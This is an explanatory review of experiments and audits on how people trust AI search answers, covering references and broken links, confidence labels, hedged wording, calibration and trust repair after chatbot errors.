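In March and April 2024, 4,927 US adults rated answers to the same nine searches. Five were about policy disputes, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime. The others were about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults and climate change. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Everyone read the same text, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six presentations:

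- the text alone, with a statement that AI had written it
- the text in the layout of an ordinary Google result, with a statement that AI had not written it
- the AI version with clickable references
- the AI version with green and orange highlighting to show certainty
- the AI version with the percentage of users who had found such answers helpful
- the AI version with a note on how the system works and what its limits are

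After each answer, people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged the five to get a trust score. People who gave a high rating on one item tended to do so on the others, though this was least true of bias. In a sixth rating, people said whether they would share the answer with a friend interested in the topic. Neither measure shows whether people relied on the answers, because they never had to answer a question or make a decision themselves.

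The table compares each presentation with the plain AI version.

| Presentation | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| References | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Colour-coded certainty | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| User ratings | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Note on how the system works | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

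These effects are small. Average trust would rise by 0.09 if people gave one extra point on one of the five items for slightly less than half of the answers.

Li and Aral report that people trust AI search less than traditional search, but the 0.04-point difference could easily be chance. Their main analysis treats each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine people, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. They also ran a check that avoids this problem, reshuffling people between groups to see how often chance alone would produce such a difference. In that check, the AI label had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.27), though it still reduced willingness to share (p = 0.02). The effect of references on trust was still significant, but the evidence for it was weaker than in the main analysis (p = 0.03). The effect of colour coding remained clearly significant.

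User ratings seemed to have no effect because good and bad ones cancelled out. The researchers made up the percentages, using 65% to 95% for some answers and 5% to 35% for others. Trust was 0.21 points lower with the low percentages.

### One bad link

In the group with references, each person saw some answers with their original links and others in which the researchers had replaced one link. The replacement link was broken for five of the searches and led to an irrelevant page for two. Answers with a bad link were rated 0.02 points lower on trust and 0.01 lower on willingness to share, but both differences could be due to chance. People spent the most time on the first answer they saw, but a bad link there had no significant effect on their trust either.

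Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken", but their results support the narrower claim that people seldom notice one bad link. A broken link looks like any other until someone clicks on it. The answer's text also stayed the same, so people who still trusted it weren't necessarily making a mistake.

Google's original answers to the remaining two searches were flawed, so the researchers left their links alone. The answer on how governments fight inflation included policies for fighting deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References still made people trust this answer significantly more. They had no significant effect on trust in the other flawed answer, which gave a narrower age range for a vaccine booster than its source. The inflation result is only one of nine, but it is more worrying than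 the broken links because the answer itself was wrong.

People given references clicked 0.3 more times per page than those without and stayed about six seconds longer. But the researchers can't tell how many links people opened, because they counted every click on the page, including clicks on the rating questions. They also found that people who trusted the AI more clicked more, but this doesn't show that those people opened more links, since most of the people in that analysis had no references to click on.

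### Who responded most

References raised trust most among people without a college degree, people who had not worked in technology, and Democrats. The paper's discussion also lists people with little experience of generative AI, but in its results the effect did not vary significantly with how often people used generative AI.

Graduates, technology workers and frequent users of generative AI trusted AI results more than other people did, and Republicans trusted them more than Democrats did. The note on how the system works did not change trust on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI.

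### What the colours meant

Li and Aral told participants that green highlighting meant Google had found similar content online, and that orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The colours therefore reflected outside evidence more than the AI's confidence in its own statements, although Li and Aral describe the highlighting as a sign of that confidence.

They also conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether confidence is high or low, but the experiment can't show this because nobody saw an answer with only green highlighting. Answers had either both colours or only orange, and trust was 0.34 points lower with only orange than with both. If between a third and a half of the answers had only orange, the average drop of 0.16 implies that highlighting in both colours changed trust by between −0.04 and +0.01. Almost all of the lost trust would then have come from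 the orange-only answers, which carried a warning and no reassurance.

It is reasonable to lose trust in an answer if the statements marked orange in it are doubtful. The researchers chose statements that they had found conflicting evidence for, but they didn't measure whether people doubted only those statements or the whole answer.

### How links can raise trust and still reduce over-reliance

Kim and colleagues used real, relevant links and recorded which answers people gave. Li and Aral included bad links and recorded only ratings. The two results are compatible if people who open a link learn from the source, while others are reassured just by seeing that there is a link.

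For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people got answers with no citations, and others got one or five. For some of those with citations, the researchers replaced the real ones with random web addresses taken from other participants' questions. Random citations also raised trust, but less than real ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did, although *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites other research in which more citations made answers seem more credible, whether or not the citations supported the claims.

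People could see a citation's address by moving the mouse over it, and did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%). When they checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, no higher than for answers without citations (7.73). This suggests that checking removed the extra trust that an irrelevant citation produced. But people who were already doubtful may have been more likely to check. They also saw only the address, so the experiment doesn't show how reading the page would have affected their trust.

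Some simple arithmetic shows how the balance could tip either way. Suppose that a share q of people open the links. Adding links raises acceptance of wrong answers by a points among people who don't open them and lowers it by b points among people who do. The overall effect is:

change in over-reliance = (1 − q) × a − q × b

If a is 3 and b is 20, links reduce over-reliance when more than 13% of people open them. Over-reliance would rise by 0.7 points at the 10% rate in Ding and colleagues' experiment and fall by 3 points at the 26% rate in Kim and colleagues'. If the linked pages seldom exposed errors, so that b was only 5, 38% of people would have to open the links for over-reliance to fall.

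The values of a and b are invented. The real value of a could be close to zero, since Kim and colleagues found no sign that unopened links made people accept more wrong answers. The only evidence that unopened links reassure people comes from trust ratings. b depends on what people find when they click, which several recent audits have measured.

### Whether the cited pages exist

Most links from current AI search tools work, but some are still invented. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten systems, most of them models from 2024 and 2025 with web search. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the links failed to open, and 3–13% both failed to open and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The second range could slightly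 overstate how many links were invented, because the archive doesn't have every real page.

The worst result came from a "deep research" agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report. It averaged 113 links per question, far more than anyone is likely to check. But invented links are fairly easy to prevent. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for testing links, the share of broken links fell below 1%.

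Google's AI Overviews seem to have few dead links. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 overviews in March and April 2026 and failed to retrieve text from fewer than 1% of the cited pages they tried, which excluded social media pages. References to news articles may be less reliable. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that AI search tools invented links and cited copied versions of articles.

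### Whether the pages support the claims

A cited page may be real and on topic but still not support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports in *Cited but Not Verified*. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the cited claims. The scoring was strict because the researchers assumed that a link at the end of a passage was meant to support every earlier sentence without its own link.

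Three audits of Google's AI Overviews produced very different figures. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, many of them about sport and entertainment. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an analysis that the AI company Oumi carried out for the *New York Times* using difficult trivia questions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit from September 2026 that used realistic health questions.

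| Searches | What the checker compared each claim with | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|
| Trending topics | All the pages cited in the overview | 89% |
| Trivia | Only the passages that the links pointed to | 67% |
| Health | The pages cited for that particular statement | 57% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the middle column. A fact that appears on one cited page counts as supported in the first audit, but might not in the third if the overview attached it to a different page. The health questions were also longer and more complex. Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of health claims, but that figure comes from only 74 overviews on trending topics.

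All three audits used AI models as checkers, and the health figure is especially uncertain. Agnoli and colleagues' model found support for 47% of the cited statements. They raised this to 57% (margin of error 45% to 69%) because human reviewers had been more lenient. Xu and colleagues' 89% may be too low, because their checker couldn't read social media pages and some pages had changed since Google wrote the overview.

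Oumi also compared overviews from two versions of Google's Gemini model on the same 158 questions. The newer version gave more correct answers (94% against 89%), but more of its overviews combined a correct answer with at least one unsupported claim (56% against 37%). The 56% is a share of all the answers, and the unsupported claim may have been an extra detail, so The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* wasn't quite right to report that 56% of correct answers "could not be verified" through the links. Google said the study had "serious holes", and a spokesperson objected that the trivia questions were unlike real searches and that some of the reference answers were wrong.

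In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), three AI models answered unsolved biomedical research questions. Almost all of the papers they cited existed, but only 37% fully supported the claim they were cited for, while 47% partly supported it and 16% did not support it.

### What someone who clicks would find

Unsupported claims are harder to spot than broken links. In Xu and colleagues' audit, the cited pages contradicted 2.7% of claims and did not mention another 7.0%. A reader can notice a contradiction on one page, but would have to read every cited page, typically eight, to be sure that none contains the claim. In one of Agnoli and colleagues' examples, a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages did.

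A claim that is missing from its cited source isn't necessarily false. Agnoli and colleagues scored the overviews against criteria written by doctors, and found no relationship between how accurate an overview was and how well its sources supported it. Overviews without citations earned 40% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39% for those with citations. The presence of references was therefore a poor reason to trust a health overview more.

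Checking sources may be more useful for simple facts. In Oumi's trivia data, roughly two-thirds of the claims in correct overviews had support, compared with about half of those in incorrect ones. Finding no support for a claim would have given a reader only a weak reason to doubt the answer, because many correct overviews also had unsupported claims.

Most links in ordinary use are real and on topic, which makes them more like the links in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but people's behaviour is probably closer to what Ding and colleagues saw. Agnoli and colleagues, citing the Pew Research Center, say that people rarely check an overview against its sources. Kim and colleagues' participants, by contrast, were asked to find the right answer and had only a few links to look at. Links therefore probably reassure many more people than they inform. For simple questions, where about nine answers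 in ten are right, most of the added trust will go to right answers. The risk is greater for complex health questions, where a link is weaker evidence for the sentence beside it and a wrong answer can do more harm.

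## Confidence labels and hedged wording, before and after an error is revealed

Reading a confidence label takes less effort than opening a source, so labels might help people who never click on links. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) studied labels through eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI, and an experiment with another 5,151. Labels changed people's first impression of an answer only slightly, and their trust changed far more when they learned whether the answer was right.

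### One answer on a phone screen

In the experiment, each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one of three questions: how to care for a snake plant, how fast a 2 kg block accelerates under a force of 4 newtons, or what dose of labetalol to take for high blood pressure. The researchers randomly chose whether the answer was right. The wrong answers recommended watering the plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

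They also chose at random what appeared with the answer:

- nothing
- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a confidence of 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources, with wording such as "Plant experts agree" or a warning that few sources gave the same instructions

The high and low versions appeared equally often with right and wrong answers. People looked at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds and rated it. The researchers then told them whether the chatbot was right and had them rate it again. All ratings ran from 1 to 5.

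| | Answer was right | Answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate it seemed, before the truth | 3.78 | 3.63 |
| Change in trust after the truth (people who saw a confidence cue) | +0.45 | −1.42 |
| Willingness to use the chatbot, after the truth | 3.58 | 1.76 |

Before learning the truth, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The 0.15-point gap in ratings roughly means that they would rate a random right answer above a random wrong one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anyone who remembered some school physics could have caught the error about the block, but people who saw a confidence cue were not significantly better at spotting it than at spotting the wrong drug dose. In the survey, 95% of people said they were at least somewhat confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy.

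The confidence shown with an answer affected its accuracy rating about as much as whether the answer was true. Answers shown with high confidence had an average accuracy rating of 3.77, compared with 3.62 for those shown with low confidence. The size of this effect didn't differ significantly between percentages and the other cues, even though "30%", taken literally, means the answer is probably wrong.

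The type of display mattered even less. The six types did not differ significantly in how accurate they made the answers seem. People initially had slightly more trust when they saw plain labels or source icons than when they saw percentages, but this difference disappeared once they knew whether the answer was right.

Warren and colleagues suggest that the effects may have been small because people had no decision to make and therefore little reason to study the display. People saw the display as a screenshot, so they couldn't click on the source icons. The experiment also didn't measure reliance, so it is weak evidence about how labels affect it.

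### How far low confidence softened the fall in trust

Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who saw a high-confidence cue and 0.41 among those who saw a low-confidence cue, across both right and wrong answers. The difference seems to have been larger after errors. By a rough calculation from the published test statistics, a low-confidence cue reduced the fall after an error from about 1.5 points to 1.3.

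Part of that difference may arise because people who saw low confidence started with less trust. If one person's trust falls from 3.5 to 2.0 and another's falls from 3.3 to 2.0, the second fall is smaller, but both end up with the same level of trust. The cue had already lowered accuracy ratings by 0.15 points before anyone learned the truth, so lower starting trust could explain much of the difference. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the cue's effect on the change in trust differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.02).

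Warren and colleagues infer that cautious confidence displays may be preferable, because trust fell more after confident errors than after correct answers given with low confidence. But even without confidence labels, trust would have fallen more after wrong answers than after correct ones. A chatbot that labeled most of its answers "low confidence" would also make people reject more correct ones. In the betting game, people bet less even after seeing correct answers given with low confidence.

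Trust fell sharply after an error partly because participants saw only one answer from the chatbot, so it had been wrong every time they had seen it. People who use a chatbot daily can weigh an error against hundreds of good answers. In the survey, 81% of people said a chatbot had given them false information at least once in the past 30 days, yet all of them still used AI at least monthly.

The fall after an error was also about three times as large as the rise after a right answer, which is unsurprising because most people had expected the answer to be largely accurate.

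### What people think "confidence" means

The interviews suggest another reason for the weak effect of the labels. The eight participants, aged 16 to 29, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence would mean. Their interpretations, and others that Warren and colleagues draw from the interviews, included:

- the probability that the answer is right
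- the share of the answer that is accurate
- the share of the answer that comes from the cited source, or how closely it follows that source
- how far different sources agree
- a sign that the AI has already checked the answer

Several people switched between meanings during one interview.

These readings have very different practical consequences. If 85% is the chance that an answer is right, about one such answer in seven is wrong. If it is the share of each answer that is accurate, almost every long answer contains a mistake. Someone who thinks it means the AI has double-checked the answer may see no reason to check it themselves. One participant described reacting to high confidence this way.

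Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, though some objected that a percentage is vague if nobody explains how the system calculated it. A 17-year-old said he would want 100% confidence for anything about his health. He said he would be "very mad" and would probably stop using AI if a confident answer turned out to be wrong. In the experiment, the difference between confident and unconfident errors was much smaller than his reaction suggests.

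People also seem to want confidence information more than they seek it out. In the survey, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about a medical question. But asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer, well behind searching online or looking at its sources.

Warren and colleagues write that confidence cues appeared less effective for medical answers, where people say they need them most. Their tests don't clearly support this, because the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics. People did trust the medical answers less than the gardening ones, whatever cue they saw.

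### "I'm not sure, but..."

A chatbot can also express doubt in its own sentences, where readers are less likely to miss it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But*, before some of them studied explanations and links. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web freely. Most also saw AI answers based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of the answers they saw were wrong.

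One group saw AI answers with no hedging. In a second group, half of the answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in a third, half began with impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge.

| Group and type of answer | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
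|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| "I'm not sure" group, answers without a hedge | 92% | 44% |
| "I'm not sure" group, hedged answers | 89% | 52% |
| "It's not clear" group, answers without a hedge | 95% | 33% |
| "It's not clear" group, hedged answers | 83% | 48% |

Each question had two options, so anyone who answered incorrectly when the AI was wrong had given the AI's answer. People adopted 67% of the wrong answers from the AI that never hedged, and about half of the wrong answers that came with a hedge. Even the rate for hedged answers is well above the 35% of cases in which people without AI gave the same wrong answer.

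Over all eight questions, people in the "I'm not sure" group got 73% right, compared with 64% for those whose AI never hedged. Those who saw the impersonal wording got 68% right, which was not significantly better than no hedging. People without AI got 74% right and were the fastest, but this AI was right only half the time.

The two hedging groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or in how often they agreed with the AI, although Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects. Within the groups, an impersonal hedge lowered agreement by 14 points and a first-person one by only 6. Part of the first-person group's advantage came from answers with no hedge, where its members adopted 56% of the wrong answers instead of 67%. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made people warier of the rest, although the difference could also be chance.

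The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they contained no information about which answers were wrong. The hedges seem to have helped by prompting people to check. People in the first-person group said they searched the web themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others, and some wrote that they opened the links or went to Google when the AI seemed unsure.

Random hedging would be less useful with a better AI, because it also leads people to reject some right answers. Adding a hedge improves accuracy on average if the answer's chance of being right is below this level:

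gain when the AI is wrong / (gain when the AI is wrong + loss when the AI is right)

For first-person hedges, the gain was 8.4 points and the loss 3.0, so hedging breaks even when 74% of the AI's answers are correct. For impersonal hedges, the gain was 15.2 points and the loss 11.7, so the break-even point is 57%. These estimates are very imprecise because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, but they suggest that a system should hedge only the answers it is likely to get wrong.

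Hedging also made people less willing to use the system. People in the first-person group rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 when the system never hedged, though they didn't rate it as less trustworthy on a separate set of questions.

People also disagreed about what the hedges meant. Most took them to mean that the system couldn't find a clear answer. Others thought the system was hedging to avoid liability or to appear more human, which would give them less reason to check the answer.

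Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer when they have no other information to judge it by. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested many phrases in a simulated trivia task. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The paper's percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase probably had only about 25 responses, and the order of similar phrases may not mean much. Hedging affected Kim and colleagues' participants far less, perhaps because they read a full answer with links after the hedge.

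### What models know and what readers think they know

To hedge the right answers, a system needs to estimate which ones are doubtful. Language models have such an estimate in the probability they assign to an answer, which users don't normally see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this internal confidence with people's estimates of whether the model was right.

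In the first set of experiments, 122 people each read 40 answers with the model's usual explanation and estimated the chance that each was correct. Some saw multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and others saw short trivia questions. The researchers measured calibration with the expected calibration error. They measured discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, with the area under the curve, or AUC:

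AUC = the probability that a random right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: readers | AUC: model | AUC: readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

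Readers of the usual explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling which answers were right. The models' internal confidence was a fairly good guide to this, but the explanations didn't convey it to readers.

The evidence that people overestimate accuracy is less general. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the trivia questions in the experiment but 85% of the larger set they came from. Someone who expected it to be right 85% of the time would look overconfident in the experiment but well calibrated on the larger set. Readers' calibration error for this model was also only slightly larger than the model's own. The difference in discrimination, however, was large for all three models.

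### Longer answers and matched wording

In the second set of experiments, 179 people saw answers in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the typical answer lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. The researchers again varied the wording without regard to whether the answer was right.

People trusted an answer less when its wording was less sure, as they should. But they also trusted longer answers more, even though the extra text did not help them spot errors (AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). Similarly, in the 2025 experiment on explanations and links, an explanation made wrong answers more persuasive.

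Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two already matched, such as those for "I am not sure" on answers in which the model had low confidence. In these cases, readers' AUC rose from about 0.59 to 0.69 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and from 0.60 to 0.65 for PaLM 2. Calibration also improved.

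This is promising, but no participant used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" that gave the best results on the same data. Across all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC averaged 0.65, and the average improvement was a little over half of what the best cut-offs gave. However, people might pay more attention to the wording if they had learned it was reliable.

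In the multiple-choice experiments, wording matched to the model's confidence helped people tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Hedging did improve accuracy in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people could search the web. Knowing that an answer is doubtful seems to help mainly when people can check it elsewhere.

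### When the stated confidence is wrong

Matching a model's wording to its internal confidence works only if that confidence is fairly accurate. The confidence models state is often too high, by an average of 9 points in tests by Michael and colleagues. That is close to the 10 points of overconfidence in Li and colleagues' city-photo experiments, where every version of the AI was right 70% of the time.

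The table gives the results for 30 photos that people judged before and after seeing the AI's suggestion. "Help" means the feedback and the statement about the AI's calibration that people in the second experiment got during ten practice photos.

| AI's average stated confidence | Adopted its advice, no help | Gain in accuracy, no help | Adopted its advice, with help | Gain in accuracy, with help |
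|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

Misstating the AI's confidence by ten points in either direction reduced the benefit of using it by about 40%. Without help, people adopted too many wrong suggestions when the AI was overconfident and rejected too many right ones when it was underconfident.

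Helping people recognize that the AI was overconfident didn't fix this. They adopted its advice 46% of the time, compared with 59% for the version that stated its confidence accurately, though both gave equally good advice. They could in principle have subtracted ten points from each stated confidence and kept using the advice.

The researchers' explanation of overconfidence may have contributed to this overreaction. Their example was an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. But their example of underconfidence also had a 20-point gap, and people who read it hardly increased their use of the AI. Learning of any flaw in the confidence score seems to have made people doubt the AI's answers, as Li and colleagues conclude. They prefer to make the score accurate in the first place.

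### Apologies, explanations and promises

After an error reduces trust, a system can try to restore it. Most research on trust repair is about robots. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists four common strategies: apologies, denials, explanations and promises. Apologies are meant to encourage forgiveness, and explanations are meant to tell people what went wrong. The results of these strategies have been mixed so far.

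*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews research in which explaining a failure and apologising for it was among the most effective combinations of responses. Specific explanations worked better than generic ones. Promises are riskier, since a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had offered no response. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of apologies by AI systems, finds only some support for including an explanation, and no consensus.

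Apologies, explanations and promises seem to lose their effect as failures accumulate, according to evidence described in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026). *When Robots Say No* (2025) discusses an experiment on repeated failures in which no strategy for repairing trust restored it to its original level, though the robot may have failed again before trust had time to recover.

An explanation can also raise trust for the wrong reasons. *When Robots Say No* cites a navigation experiment in which blaming outside factors repaired trust best. A designer who chose explanations only for their effect on trust might therefore favour blaming outside factors even when the system was at fault.

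*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* provides the closest evidence on chatbots' factual errors. In the study, a social chatbot called Drew made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The 120 participants then saw a correction from Drew, an expert chatbot or a web page. All three reduced belief in the false claim about equally. Participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when Drew made the correction and 4.8 when another source did. Their ratings of Drew's expertise showed a similar gap.

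The researchers measured credibility only once, at the end, and in every group Drew made an error that someone corrected. The experiment therefore shows that self-correction was better for Drew's reputation than the alternatives, but it doesn't show whether self-correction restored trust to its earlier level.

### Whether repair helps people spot the next error

None of these trust-repair studies shows that an apology helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. There is little reason to expect it to, because an apology for one answer contains no information about whether the next one is right. If an apology only makes people more willing to accept answers, it will help only when the system is usually right.

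Accurate confidence scores seem to do more than feedback and warnings to restore people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the betting game, people who had seen five confident errors judged answers almost as well as the control group once the scores were reliable again, though their bets stayed low. In Li and colleagues' experiment, where the scores remained misleading, feedback and a warning did not improve people's judgment in this way.

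A chatbot that corrects itself shows people exactly which claim was wrong, but it may also make them think that it will catch its other mistakes. One of Drew's users said that the correction had reinforced their trust in it to provide accurate information. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right and later corrects 2 of its 10 errors. Of the 98 answers it leaves alone, 92% are right, barely more than the original 90%. If it corrected 8 of the 10, the figure would be 98%, and the extra trust would be justified. A user who has seen only one correction can't tell what share of its errors the chatbot corrects.
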